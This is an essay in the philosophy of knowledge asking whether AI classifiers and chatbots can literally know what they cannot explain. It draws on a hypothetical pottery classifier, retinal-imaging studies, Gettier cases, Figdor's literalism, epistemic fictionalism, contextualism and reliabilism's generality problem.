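# Can a system know what it cannot explain? Literal and metaphorical attributions of knowledge

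## What is being asked when a system is said to know

A knowledge attribution is a statement that someone or something knows that a proposition is true. Most attributions are about people, as in "Maria knows that the shop is shut." Speakers also say that a dog knows its owner is at the door, that a thermostat knows the room is cold, or that a language model (a program that produces text from statistical patterns learned from large amounts of writing) knows the capital of France. Hannon, in *Knowledge, Concept of*, counts "know" among the ten most common verbs in English and adds that it allegedly has an equivalent in every human language.

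Philosophers built their theories of knowledge mainly around people, and researchers disagree about how far those theories extend. Yildirim and Paul credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a grasp of statistical connections good enough for useful predictions, without the grounded concepts that people have. Goddu, Noë and Thompson argue for the claim in the title of their reply, *LLMs don’t know anything*. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes of this kind to deep disagreements about language and cognition. Some of the disagreement is shallower, because people who argue over whether a machine knows something are often answering different questions. A small example helps to distinguish these questions.

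### The pottery classifier

Suppose a museum owns a classifier, a program that takes a photograph of a pottery fragment and outputs the name of the culture that made it. Its builders trained it on photographs of fragments whose origins were documented in excavation records. They then tested it on 1,000 other fragments, 200 from each of five cultures, and it named the right culture for 960 of them. The classifier outputs only a name, so it cannot cite any feature of a fragment to support its answer. Its builders cannot cite one either, because they can inspect every number inside the program and still have no idea what property of the clay or paint those numbers respond to.

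The museum has connected a chatbot to the classifier so that visitors can ask about what they see. A visitor photographs a fragment, and the classifier outputs "Toltec", the name of a people who lived in central Mexico before the Aztecs. The chatbot then writes, "I know this piece is Toltec."

Real systems come close to this. In *Applications of deep learning to decorated ceramic typology and classification*, Pawlowicz and Downum trained a network to sort fragments of Tusayan White Ware, a painted pottery of the American Southwest. It did about as well as four expert archaeologists, and sometimes better. According to Northern Arizona University, where the project took place, archaeologists often disagree over a fragment's type and may themselves struggle to explain how they decide.

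In a starker case, from eye medicine, human experts cannot do the task at all. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a network on more than 170,000 photographs of the back of the eye to identify the patient's sex. It was right on 86.5% of held-back photographs from the same collection and on 78.6% of 252 photographs from a London eye hospital. Clinicians knew of no distinct feature that separates the sexes in these photographs, and *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that ophthalmologists do no better than chance. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, still call the features behind such predictions elusive.

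### The parts of "S knows that p"

Philosophers usually discuss attributions of knowledge in the form "S knows that p", where S is the knower and p a proposition. This form leaves out knowing a person and knowing how to ride a bicycle. The distinction matters for the museum because the dispute is over whether anything there knows *that* this fragment is Toltec, not over whether the classifier can sort pottery.

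Truth is the least contested requirement for knowledge, because nobody can know what is false. When the classifier labels an Aztec piece "Toltec", nobody learns from it that the piece is Toltec, however accurate the classifier usually is. Being true is also different from being marked correct on a test. In the eye study by Korot and colleagues, one patient's reported sex differed from their genetic sex. The network's output matched the genetic sex but was scored as an error.

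Belief comes next and already causes difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* explains the relevant kind as outright belief, which is closer to commitment than to high confidence. A network's score of 0.9 for "Toltec" looks more like confidence. Some philosophers, though, doubt that knowledge requires belief. In a 1966 case from Colin Radford, Albert takes a quiz on English history and thinks he is guessing, but he correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603 and gets most of the other questions right. Radford held that Albert knows the date without believing it, and later experiments found that many ordinary speakers react the same way. Critics reply either that Albert has a tacit belief or that he doesn't know. The classifier also answers well without conviction, but the comparison gives only limited help. Albert once learned his history and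 holds thousands of other beliefs, so crediting him with one more is a small step, whereas the classifier would be credited with its first.

The remaining part has to exclude lucky guesses. If William is sure, for no reason, that a tossed coin will land tails, and it does, he was right but did not know. Guessing at random among five cultures would correctly identify about 200 of the museum's 1,000 pieces, so the classifier's 960 correct answers were not luck. But that figure covers the whole test, and the visitor is asking about one fragment. All 40 errors might have been pieces from other cultures that the classifier labeled Toltec. In that case, it answered "Toltec" 240 times and was right 200 times, or five times in six.

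The traditional analysis calls the missing part justification:

S knows that p if and only if

- p is true,
- S believes that p, and
- S is justified in believing that p.

Philosophers use JTB to abbreviate the view that knowledge is justified true belief. The view is less traditional than its reputation suggests, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that its attackers were the first to spell it out, in the twentieth century. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier 1963), Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job and, unknown to him, he also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is justified, but it is true only by coincidence, so he does not know it.

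The same accident can happen in the museum. Suppose a restorer patched the visitor's fragment with modern filler, and the classifier responds to the filler as it does to Toltec clay, but the piece happens to be Toltec anyway. The output is true and comes from a process with an excellent record, yet it is right by chance. Philosophers have proposed many repairs to the formula, including reliabilism, the view that a true belief is knowledge when it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* reports no consensus that any of them has fully succeeded. So it is safer to leave the last part of the formula open, as whatever excludes lucky guesses, than to assume that it means having reasons.

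### What "explain or reproduce" covers

A sceptic in the museum might say that the machine cannot know, because it cannot explain or reproduce its answer. But "explain or reproduce its answer" covers five different abilities, and with small changes the invented system could have any one of them without the other four.

A system can repeat a stored answer however the question is worded, even if the answer is wrong. Suppose the chatbot has stored the word "Toltec" beside the fragment's catalogue number, and the museum has since deleted the photograph and shut down the classifier. Visitors can ask who made the piece, whether it is Toltec, or whether it is Aztec, and the replies will agree for years. But nothing in the system can now work out the answer again or support it, and neither the system nor the staff can say how it was reached.

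Deriving the answer afresh means going back to the evidence and arriving at the same result without consulting a stored copy. The classifier does this whenever it processes a new photograph of the fragment. It can do so even inside a system that fails at rewording. For example, the chatbot might pass a question to the classifier only if it contains the word "culture", and make something up when a visitor asks which people made the pot. A more demanding version is to rebuild the whole system and check whether it gives the same result. Because training starts from random settings that can affect the outcome, Korot and colleagues trained their network a second time to the same specifications. It again reached an AUC of 0.93. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) This didn't bring them any closer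 to knowing which features produced the result.

A system can also give reasons for its answer, which means offering considerations that support the proposition, whether or not they caused the answer. Suppose the chatbot has access to the dig records and reports that the fragment came from a layer with mostly Toltec ware. That is a good reason, though it played no part in the classifier's verdict. Because the layer is mixed, the record makes "Toltec" more likely but not certain, and if the classifier is offline, the chatbot may well answer "Aztec" when the next visitor phrases the question differently. The classifier's score of 960 in 1,000 is also a reason, but it concerns the source of the answer, not the pot, and a chatbot can offer it only if someone has supplied it.

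Research on the eye has produced reasons of the first sort. Yamashita and colleagues predict sex from 42 measurements that people can name, using a statistical method whose workings they can inspect. Women, they report, tend to have more oval optic discs, blood vessels closer to the centre of the retina and a greener tint around the disc. Anyone may cite these as grounds for saying that a photograph shows a woman's eye. They are not thereby an account of what the neural networks respond to. The method was right for 80.4% of people over 40, and the researchers themselves suspect that their measurements miss part of the difference. (They set this against a network with "97% accuracy", but that figure is an AUC of 0.97, which is a different measure.)

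Describing the process that produced an answer is different again, and it counts as self-explanation when the system itself gives the description. If the classifier keeps a log, the chatbot can truthfully report that the program resized the image, passed it through fifty layers of arithmetic and picked the culture with the largest final number. This report contains nothing about clay or paint that would support "Toltec". The chatbot still cannot cite the test score if nobody has told it, or run the process again if the photograph is gone. It may guess differently if someone rewords the question. The museum's staff may never have seen the log.

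Finally, an operator, meaning anyone who builds, runs or relies professionally on the system, may be able to describe the process. Suppose that after months of experiments the builders discover that the classifier responds to the grain of crushed stone in the clay. Their discovery does not change the classifier, which still outputs one word. They could switch it off permanently and still describe how it used to work.

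This ability comes in degrees, as the eye study shows. An automated service had chosen the network's design, so Korot and colleagues knew even less about it than builders usually do. They could still learn something from its results. The network was right for 85.4% of the hospital patients whose fovea, the central spot of the retina, was healthy, and for 69.4% of those with disease there. This suggests that the useful information lies in the fovea, but it doesn't reveal what that information is, and the process remains largely opaque to the people who made the network.

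The museum's original system works out its answers afresh and, if the chatbot passes every question on faithfully, gives the same answers when the questions are reworded. It lacks the other three abilities. The sceptic who says that the system can neither explain nor reproduce its answer is therefore wrong about reproducing it. The sceptic's conclusion also does not follow from the JTB formula alone, since the formula includes none of the five abilities. Someone would first have to argue that being justified requires one of them.

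### Literal, true, and proper to say

A visitor who objects when a system says "I know this piece is Toltec" could have three different complaints. The first is that the word "know", in its ordinary sense, does not apply to such a system. The second is that the word applies, but the system does not know that the piece is Toltec. The third is that the system does know, but is not entitled to say so.

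Whether an attribution is literal depends on what the speaker means by the word. On a literal reading, "knows" names the same state or capacity as it does in ordinary statements about people. A curator who says that the machine knows its pots may mean only that it sorts them well, using "knows" as a metaphor or in a thinner technical sense. People also use the word loosely about one another. Most epistemologists treat the sentence "Many Americans knew in 2016 that Hillary Clinton would win the presidential election" as an exaggeration. A harder case, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a teacher who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria and simply counts the correct answers. Some philosophers take this to show that "know" has a second, lightweight sense that requires only true belief, while others call it loose talk. If such a sense exists, the chatbot's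 sentence faces one fewer obstacle, but the belief requirement remains.

A literal attribution of knowledge can still be false. Someone may mean literally that the classifier knows a piece is Toltec when the piece is one of the 40 it got wrong. The curator's metaphor, meanwhile, may convey something accurate.

Whether the attribution is true also depends on who S is. In the museum case, S could be the classifier, the chatbot, the two connected together, or perhaps the builders. The classifier has the tested link to the pots, while the chatbot may have received only a word. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that software which lets a language model call on other programs routinely gives statements the status of knowledge with no connection between their justification and what makes them true, and calls this "an architectural form of the Gettier problem". The museum's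 system is better placed, since its classifier has a record of identifying pots correctly. But connecting the chatbot to the classifier does not by itself make that record the chatbot's own, and an attribution that is true of one candidate may be false of another.

Even if those questions are settled in the chatbot's favor, the objection to its saying that it knows still applies. *The Polite Liar* (2025) sets aside whether language models have knowledge and asks whether their outputs function as knowledge claims, meaning assertions presented as justified and reliable. By that standard, a program that says a parcel will arrive on Tuesday without having any tracking data has made an unjustified assertion, even if the parcel arrives then. The same is true of the chatbot if the museum disconnects the classifier and the chatbot keeps writing "I know this piece is Toltec" under every photograph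 and is right about one time in five.

People, too, can know something without being entitled to say "I know", and vice versa. If Radford is right, Albert knows when Elizabeth died, but it would be strange for him to say "I know it was 1603" when he thinks he is guessing. Smith could say "I know" about the ten coins in good faith, with evidence most people would accept, and still not know.

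## How to tell a literal attribution from a metaphorical one

A curator may say that the classifier knows its pots, and a dog owner may say that the dog knows who is at the door. Do they mean the same thing by "knows" as they would when talking about a colleague? Philosophers have argued over such questions mostly with examples from biology, because biologists write such sentences in peer-reviewed papers. Figdor (2014), in *On the proper domain of psychological predicates*, compares the claim that four-month-old infants prefer displays that resemble human walking to displays of random motion with the claim that a certain type of neuron prefers inputs whose frequency matches its own electrical rhythm.

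The philosopher Carrie Figdor later wrote a book about such sentences, *Pieces of Mind* (2018), which distinguishes four ways to read the one about the neuron. *Cognition beyond the human domain* (García Rodríguez, 2020) arranges them as a series of questions. The first is whether the sentence means anything, and those who say no hold the nonsense view. If it does mean something, the next question is whether the verb is literal, and those who say no read it as a metaphor. If the verb is literal, the last question is whether it picks out the same property in neurons as in infants. Those who say no give it a technical meaning, while those who say yes, including Figdor, are Literalists.

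### Four ways to read the sentence

Maxwell Bennett, a neuroscientist, and Peter Hacker, a Wittgensteinian philosopher, argue that it is nonsense to apply psychological words to brains, because the meaning of such a word includes the behavior that entitles us to apply it. Someone who understands "pain" knows that crying and limping are grounds for saying that a person is in pain. A brain cannot cry or limp, so nothing it did could be grounds for saying that it is in pain. On this view, a neuroscientist who writes that the brain believes something has broken the rules for using "believe", rather than made a factual mistake that a better scanner could correct. A dog passes this test easily, since it whines, hesitates and runs to the door. A thermostat does only one thing, and it is hard to say what would count as its doubting or forgetting the temperature.

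Figdor replies that the rules for using words change. She points out that the Greek word behind "neuron" originally referred to plant fibres. According to García Rodríguez, she thinks mathematical models in the life sciences have already changed the rules for some psychological words.

John Searle thinks sentences of this kind make sense, but only as metaphors. A gardener who says her lawn is thirsty means that it looks and behaves as if it were thirsty, not that it feels anything. Searle calls this "as-if" intentionality. (Intentionality is the property of being about something, as beliefs and desires are.) His best argument for separating as-if from real intentionality is that if as-if wanting were a kind of wanting, almost everything in nature would have a mind. Water running downhill, for example, finds the easiest path to the bottom as if it wanted to get there and knew the way.

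Daniel Dennett rejects the contrast between literal and as-if belief. Taking what he calls the intentional stance toward a system means predicting its behavior by assuming that it has the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purposes, and that it acts on them rationally. If this strategy reliably works for a system, and we would lose predictive power by giving it up, then for Dennett the system is a believer, and no further fact settles whether it *really* believes. He does not conclude that everything has a mind. In an example that Figdor mentions, we could explain why a lectern stays put by saying that it wants to, but we could already predict that it would stay put. The strategy improves our predictions slightly more for a thermostat, far more for a dog, and more still for a person, but Dennett sees no point on this scale where as-if belief becomes real belief.

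Some people invoke the intentional stance to say that fruit flies decide only metaphorically, while people literally decide. Figdor, in *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, a blog post about her book, calls this incoherent because the stance does not distinguish humans from non-humans. But when Dennett himself discusses the parts of a brain rather than whole systems, he treats the human use of psychological concepts as the "home" case and other uses as derivative.

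That thought leads to the technical reading, on which the verb has acquired an additional meaning. Figdor distinguishes two versions. On the behaviorist version, "the fly decided" means only that the fly's behavior fits a certain pattern. On the other, the verb refers to a simpler relative of the human capacity, which Figdor calls an "exsanguinated" (bloodless) property. The best argument for the second version is that explaining how a person makes decisions by pointing to parts of the brain that decide in exactly the same sense leaves the original puzzle in place, so the parts had better be doing something simpler. Yildirim and Paul's "instrumental knowledge" is a technical reading of "knows" for language models.

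Figdor objects that nobody has given a principled reason for drawing the line at humans. She does not object to behaviorism, provided that its defenders apply it to people too. But her two versions do not cover every possibility. A capacity in another species might be fully cognitive and related to ours without being a weaker form of it. Psychologists who speak of the "episodic-like" memory of scrub jays need not mean that the birds have a lesser version of human memory.

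Machery (2020), in *What do plants and bacteria want?*, argues that most of the uses that interest Figdor merely extend senses the words already had, and that those senses may be behaviorist. This makes the technical reading seem less unusual. The argument is plausible for "knows", since a teacher who counts how many students know the capital of Austria may already be using the word in a behaviorist sense. A curator who applies that sense to the classifier is using an existing meaning and hasn't shown that the classifier has a mind.

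The remaining option is the literal reading, which is a weaker claim than it sounds. In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, Figdor explains that a Literalist need not believe that neurons prefer anything, only that a sentence saying they do is the sort that could be true, with "prefer" meaning what it means when applied to people. She limits the view to living things for now, but says that advances in artificial intelligence may well remove that limit.

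Figdor's main positive argument comes from mathematical models. Psychologists describe a quick choice between two options with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates unevenly until it reaches a threshold and triggers a response. This accumulation, called drift, is slower for harder tasks. Researchers developed the model for people and then applied it to fruit flies that had to choose the stronger of two odors. As the model predicts, the flies chose less well when the odors were close in strength. Flies with a mutation in the FoxP gene took longer than normal flies to reach similar accuracy. Figdor reasons that if the equations describe decision-making in people and also fit the flies, we should read "decide" the same way in both cases.

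Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a Literalist*, replies that engineers use the equations of fluid dynamics to predict traffic flow, yet nobody infers that traffic is a liquid. A shared model shows that two things are alike in the respects the model covers, and the drift-diffusion model leaves out most of what psychologists study about decisions, such as setting a goal or retrieving options from memory. Models that include those steps have not been extended to flies. García Rodríguez adds that the equations may describe how a fly decides, once we grant that it is a decision-maker, but they don't show that it is one. These objections show that a good fit between a model and a system is not enough to establish Literalism, though they don't show that Literalism is false.

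### Pirouettes and rotations

Figdor also has an argument from language that doesn't depend on the models. Her opponents often say that psychological verbs are about people because of what the verbs mean. In the 2014 paper, she treats this as a prediction about how the verbs behave and tests it.

Some verbs do restrict their subjects. Cows moo, and ballet dancers pirouette. If someone writes that the earth pirouetted around the sun, readers take it as a metaphor, because the meaning of "pirouette" includes a dancer and the earth isn't one. But the earth and the dancer both literally rotate. To pirouette is to rotate in a particular manner, so linguists call "pirouette" a troponym of "rotate". Likewise, "munch" is a troponym of "eat" and "covet" of "want".

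Specific verbs are more likely to have restrictions like the one in "pirouette", and people use specific verbs less often. So if "prefer" were for humans only, we should expect it to be specific and rare, and to sound metaphorical with a neuron as its subject. Figdor looked up "prefer" in WordNet, a database that organizes words by meaning. The verb's most frequent sense is to like one thing better than another, and its second, nearly as frequent, is to choose between alternatives. She found no explicit restriction to humans in either sense, or in the more general verbs she could trace above them. The two senses with such a restriction, promoting one person over another and paying one creditor before the others, are both rare.

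She then looked at how linguists classify verbs. Beth Levin sorted more than 3,000 English verbs by the grammatical constructions they allow. If psychological verbs were reserved for humans, they should fall into classes of their own, but many share a class with other verbs. "See", for example, is in the same class as "detect".

An opponent could still say that "prefer" is literal in both uses but ambiguous, as "cookie" can mean a biscuit or a computer file. Linguists test for ambiguity by using a word once in a sentence that requires both meanings and checking whether it sounds like a pun. "The child and her laptop each had a cookie stored away" does. "Infants and neurons both habituate to repeated stimuli" does not, and Figdor reports the same result for "prefer". She concludes that the literal reading is the default and that anyone who reads the biologists differently must justify doing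 so.

The argument refutes the objection that the words can't apply outside the human case, but it offers less support for the claim that they do apply. We are confident that planets rotate because we know what rotation is and can check for it, not because a database lists no restriction on "rotate". The pun test is also better at detecting sharp differences of meaning than slight ones. If "prefer" has a weaker sense when applied to neurons, that sense is probably close enough to the ordinary one for the test to miss the difference.

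### Does "know" behave like "rotate"?

Figdor's leading examples are "prefer", "decide" and "communicate". "Know" appears to differ from some of these because knowing is a state and not something one does. We can say that Maria is rotating, but not that she is "knowing that the shop is shut". This difference is unimportant, because Figdor counts states as activities in a broad sense, partly on the grounds that cognitive scientists increasingly describe them as dynamic processes. Even a reader who rejects this broad sense has no reason to treat "know" differently from "prefer", which is also a state verb, as we don't say that someone is "preferring tea".

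By most of Figdor's measures, "know" is like "rotate". It is very common, and it seems to be a general term that covers more specific ones. Timothy Williamson, for example, treats seeing that it is raining and remembering that it rained as ways of knowing.

An important difference between "know" and "prefer" is that "know" requires truth. This requirement doesn't restrict "know" to humans, since it applies to the clause after "that" rather than to the verb's subject. But it is a problem for any argument from "prefer" to "know".

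A neuron's preference is for a frequency, which we can name without using a whole sentence, but "S knows that p" requires a proposition, and something about S has to determine which one. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as it cools. The bent strip might represent that the room is cold, that the air near the wall is cold, or only that the strip is cold. If a child holds an ice cube against the device, it has either made a mistake about the room or correctly registered its own temperature, depending on what the strip represents. Until someone settles that, it isn't clear what has to be true for the thermostat to know anything.

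Figdor observes that verbs outside psychology can take such complements too, as in "Success requires working long hours." She also suggests that the propositions we use to describe human attitudes may specify a way of exercising a more general capacity, as "pirouette" specifies a way of rotating. But this suggestion helps her opponent, because "know" could be like "rotate" while "know that the fragment is Toltec" is like "pirouette", and the dispute in the museum is about the longer phrase.

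The truth requirement also means that a model of a system's internal process cannot show, on its own, whether the system knows something. Suppose the strips in two thermostats have bent to the same angle, but one thermostat hangs in a cold room and the other beside an open freezer in a warm room. The same process has taken place in both, but at most one of them could know that its room is cold. The drift-diffusion model likewise describes how both right and wrong choices are made. If researchers found that a neural network reached its outputs by the same equations as a person, they would have some reason to say that the network decides, but they would still need to look outside it to find out whether it knows.

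Figdor also cites an experiment by Jesse Snedeker and Lila Gleitman in which participants had to identify a missing verb. When participants were given just the scene, the nouns in the sentence, or both, they identified "think" and "know" about 10% of the time. With information about the sentence's grammar, the figure rose to nearly 90%. Figdor takes this as evidence that the verbs carry little information about particular scenes or who is in them. That seems right, and an observer also can't simply see knowing happen, as they can with rotating.

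### The thermostat and the dog

García Rodríguez reports that Figdor finds the standard tests for metaphor inconclusive. They either give no clear result for the biologists' sentences or give one only by assuming that the verbs' core meaning is human, which is the point in dispute. Everyday tests have similar limits, but they can at least show what a speaker is committed to. Two sentences to compare are "The thermostat knows it is cold" and "The dog knows its owner is at the door."

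One test is whether the speaker can add "but not really" without taking the sentence back. Someone who says "The thermostat knows it's cold, though of course it doesn't really know anything" still conveys that the room is cold and the heating will come on. "The dog knows its owner is at the door, but it doesn't really know" sounds like a correction, made perhaps because the dog barks at every footstep. So most speakers don't use "knows" in its ordinary sense when they talk about the thermostat. The test doesn't show whether they mean it as a metaphor or in a thinner technical sense, because "but not really" is compatible with both.

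It also doesn't show whether the speaker is right. Someone who thinks that animals are mere mechanisms will add "but not really" to the sentence about the dog. People are also poor at noticing their own metaphors. O'Sullivan (2023), in *Epistemic Fictionalism*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Edinburgh, cites a study in which people recognized widespread metaphors as metaphors only 17% of the time. The word "really" can also raise the stakes. If someone asks Maria whether she *really* knows that the shop is shut, she may back down, although nobody thought she was speaking figuratively.

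One can also ask which further statements the speaker will accept. A person who says that the dog knows its owner is at the door will usually agree that the dog believes this, would be surprised to see a stranger walk in, and may fetch its lead if it wants a walk. A person who says that the thermostat knows it is cold will agree that the heating is about to come on, but not much else. An anonymous reviewer of Figdor's paper drew the same contrast, writing that reporting a human preference has an extraordinary number of consequences, whereas reporting a preference in neurons is "no more than a colorful redescription of the observed behavior."

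Figdor thinks the comment begs the question, and counting consequences indeed does not tell us how many are enough. The dog's owner will refuse some consequences too, since the dog doesn't know that the man at the door is a dentist and can't tell anyone he has arrived. These refusals may show that the dog lacks knowledge, or only that it lacks the human way of having it. García Rodríguez proposes that psychological categories have no core that every member must share. On this view, members have some features from an open-ended list, such as flexible behavior, conscious feeling and conceptual content, and humans are typical members because they have most of them. If "know" works like that, the number of accepted consequences measures how typical a case is, and there may be no point on the scale where literal use stops.

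It also helps to ask for a plain paraphrase. The thermostat's owner could express everything they meant, and express it better, with "The strip bends and closes a circuit." A paraphrase for the dog might start with "It reacts to familiar footsteps," but it would have to add that the dog reacts to the car and to the smell of a coat, that it waits at the window or goes to the door, and that it does neither when the owner is already home. The list keeps growing, and the simplest way to say what unites it is that the dog knows when its owner is there. A paraphrase can also show that the subject is figurative rather than the verb, as in "The museum knows the piece is Toltec," which usually means that the staff literally know it.

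But whether people can paraphrase an attribution depends partly on how much they have found out. Nobody can yet replace "The classifier knows Toltec ware" with a description of the features it responds to. If its builders traced its answers to the crushed stone in the clay, they could then give that description. Even a full description in other terms doesn't always show that the original was a metaphor. "Maria knows the shop is shut" would still be literal if we had a complete physical account of her brain.

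### What if all knowledge talk is metaphorical?

O'Sullivan holds that nearly all talk about knowledge is metaphorical, including our talk about one another. She calls this view epistemic fictionalism. Unlike everyone discussed so far, she denies that "Maria knows that the shop is shut" is literal.

She argues that "S knows that p" literally means that S is infallible about p, having ruled out every possibility of error. This explains why it sounds odd to say, "I know there is a castle in Edinburgh, but it might have been destroyed five minutes ago." If knowing were compatible with a chance of error, the sentence would sound normal. It also explains why arguments for scepticism are hard to dismiss. People can hardly ever rule out every possibility of error, so on a literal reading almost every claim to know is false. But speakers seldom use "S knows that p" to convey its literal content,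 just as Romeo doesn't mean it literally when he says that Juliet is the sun. They use it to convey, for instance, that S is a good source of information about p, or that it is safe to stop checking.

O'Sullivan argues that people use a metaphor, rather than saying literally that someone is a good informant, because metaphors shape how people reason. She cites experiments by Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky in which people who read about crime described as a beast favored tougher enforcement, while those who read about it described as a virus favored rehabilitation. She suggests that thinking of a good informant as an infallible one makes people careful about whom they recommend and, once they have settled on someone, keeps them from worrying about remote possibilities of error.

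An obvious objection is that "Maria knows that the shop is shut" doesn't feel like a metaphor. But neither does "We've come so far" when said by a couple who haven't travelled anywhere, and the 17% figure suggests that feelings are a poor guide here. A more serious objection is that a metaphor everyone uses all the time may be dead. Perhaps "knows" once suggested infallibility and now simply means "is a good informant". O'Sullivan thinks this would leave the appeal of scepticism unexplained, since the sceptic's remote possibilities don't show that ordinary people are unreliable.

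Contextualists explain much the same evidence without any metaphor. They hold that "knows" is literal but that its standards shift with the conversation, as the standards for "tall" shift between a nursery and a basketball team. In their usual example, a couple, Hannah and Sarah, drive past a bank on a Friday afternoon, see long queues and wonder whether to make their deposit the next day instead. Hannah was there on a Saturday two weeks ago, and if little depends on the deposit, she can truly say, "I know the bank will be open tomorrow." Now suppose that they have a bill to pay and very little money in the account, and Sarah remarks that banks change their hours. Hannah has the same evidence, but she says that she doesn't know. According to contextualists, she speaks truly both times, because the standard for "knows" is higher in the second conversation.

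O'Sullivan can accommodate the example, since how well a metaphor fits also depends on the occasion. Calling Hannah's evidence knowledge is apt only when little is at stake. She also objects to contextualism on grammatical grounds, because a person can be very tall but cannot "very know" something. Contextualists can answer that "know" resembles "tall enough", which doesn't take "very" either but still has a threshold that varies. O'Sullivan finds it simpler to call "know" a metaphor than to compare it to a kind of expression it doesn't belong to. But she concedes that metaphor may itself work by shifts of context, which could make her view a version of contextualism. The choice between the two views depends largely on whether infallibility is part of what "know" means. Someone who is content to say that Hannah knows, despite a small chance that the bank has changed its hours, has little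 reason to appeal to metaphor.

If O'Sullivan is right, however, saying that the classifier knows the fragment is Toltec "only metaphorically" does not distinguish it from a curator with thirty years of experience, because neither is infallible and so neither literally knows. In both cases the useful question is what the metaphor conveys and whether that is true. Even in the worst case described earlier, the classifier is right five times in six when it outputs "Toltec". That may be reliable enough for a curious visitor, though hardly for an auction house.

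Contextualism does not distinguish the classifier from the curator either. It concerns how strong a knower's position must be in a given conversation, and leaves open what kinds of thing can be knowers. If the classifier can know anything, a contextualist might say that it knows in the gallery but not at the auction, and she might say the same of a junior curator.

Some of what people convey by "knows" fits the curator better than the classifier. O'Sullivan's list includes the idea that a knower deserves credit for finding something out and blame if acting on it harms others, but nobody blames a classifier. So a sceptic about machine knowledge needs to do more than call the attribution a metaphor. The sceptic needs to identify something the curator has and the machine lacks, such as a belief, a reason or the ability to take responsibility for an answer.

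## Knowing without being able to give reasons

A sceptic who says that the curator has reasons and the classifier has none assumes that knowledge requires reasons. Many people would not meet that requirement. Most of us recognize a friend's voice on the telephone without being able to say what is distinctive about it, and an experienced curator may be in the same position with some of her pots. Reliabilists think such people can know anyway, because the process they use produces mostly correct answers.

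### What reliabilism requires

In the simplest version of reliabilism, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* states it, a true belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't defend it.

Much of the later discussion starts from *What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman, 1979), which is about justification, one ingredient of knowledge. Goldman noted that the ways of forming beliefs we distrust, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization, often lead to error, while those we trust, such as perception, memory and good reasoning, mostly lead to truth. He proposed that whether a belief is justified depends on how reliably the way it was formed leads to truth.

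Goldman defines a process as a repeatable way of turning inputs into beliefs. When the inputs are not beliefs, as with seeing, he judges the process by the share of resulting beliefs that are true. Even perfect logic can lead from a false premise to a false conclusion, so he judges reasoning and memory by the share of outputs that are true when the inputs are true. He also requires the input beliefs to be justified, which means that every process in a justified belief's history must be a good one.

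Goldman doesn't say how large the share of true beliefs has to be, except that it can be less than 100%. He also allows for degrees of justification. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses one far away, because distant glimpses mislead people more often. The share also depends on circumstances. A classifier that does well on a museum's own photographs may do badly on blurred ones from visitors' phones. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman 1998) adopts, for the sake of argument, William Alston's formulation, which counts a process as reliable if it would yield a high proportion of truths over a wide range of the situations we typically encounter.

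The believer does not have to know any of this. Suppose someone learned from a good book that Lincoln was born in 1809 and has since forgotten the book. She may be unable to justify the date if asked, but on Goldman's view her belief is still justified, because she had good evidence for it and memory has preserved it. He also wants to allow that animals and young children have justified beliefs, although they have no opinions about where their beliefs come from.

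### Which process?

To say how reliable a process is, we first have to specify the process, and the same sequence of events can fit many descriptions. This is called the generality problem. Conee and Feldman give the example of Smith, who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon and sees that there is a maple tree near the house. The process that led to her belief can be described as using her eyes, as judging a tree's species from the shape of a leaf, or as identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, in this case a window pane. People who use their eyes are usually right, but people who identify trees behind solid obstructions usually aren't.

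The museum's classifier has the same problem. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 test fragments, ten from each culture, were blackened by fire. The classifier named the right culture for 30 of these and mislabeled the other 20 as "Toltec". Its other 20 mistakes were on clean fragments from the other four cultures, which it confused with one another. Now a visitor photographs a blackened fragment, and the classifier correctly outputs "Toltec". How reliable was the process that produced this answer?

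| Description of the process | Right answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying a fragment | 960 of 1,000 | 96% |
| Classifying a blackened fragment | 30 of 50 | 60% |
| Labeling a blackened fragment "Toltec" | 10 of 30 | 33% |
| Classifying exactly this photograph | 1 of 1 | 100% |

If reliability means being right at least nine times in ten, the process that produced the answer counts as reliable under the first and last descriptions and unreliable under the other two. The last description is too narrow, because it would make every true belief reliable, including lucky guesses. Goldman saw this difficulty in 1979 and admitted he couldn't resolve it. He noted that we ordinarily describe processes broadly and suggested that the relevant descriptions shouldn't depend on what a particular belief is about. A restriction like that would exclude the third row, but it wouldn't settle the choice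 between 96% and 60%.

Conee and Feldman reject picking whichever row gives the verdict that seems right, because a theory explains nothing if we need to know the verdict before we can apply it. They ask for a general rule that gives plausible results and doesn't bring in some other standard under the name of reliability. A philosopher would break the second requirement by declaring that there are only two kinds of process, believing on good evidence and believing on bad evidence. That rule might give all the right answers, but it would judge beliefs by their evidence rather than by reliability. Conee and Feldman conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak".

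Reliabilists have kept trying to identify the relevant process. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Erik Olsson looks to the way ordinary people describe processes. Psychologists have found that people shown an object converge strongly on a word of middling generality, such as "dog" rather than "animal" or "labrador". When Martin Jönsson showed people film clips of characters reaching conclusions, they likewise converged on the same verbs for how the characters had done it. Jack Lyons instead draws on psychology to define the relevant process as the full procedure by which the mind handled the information, together with any conditions, such as lighting, that affect the procedure in a lawlike way.

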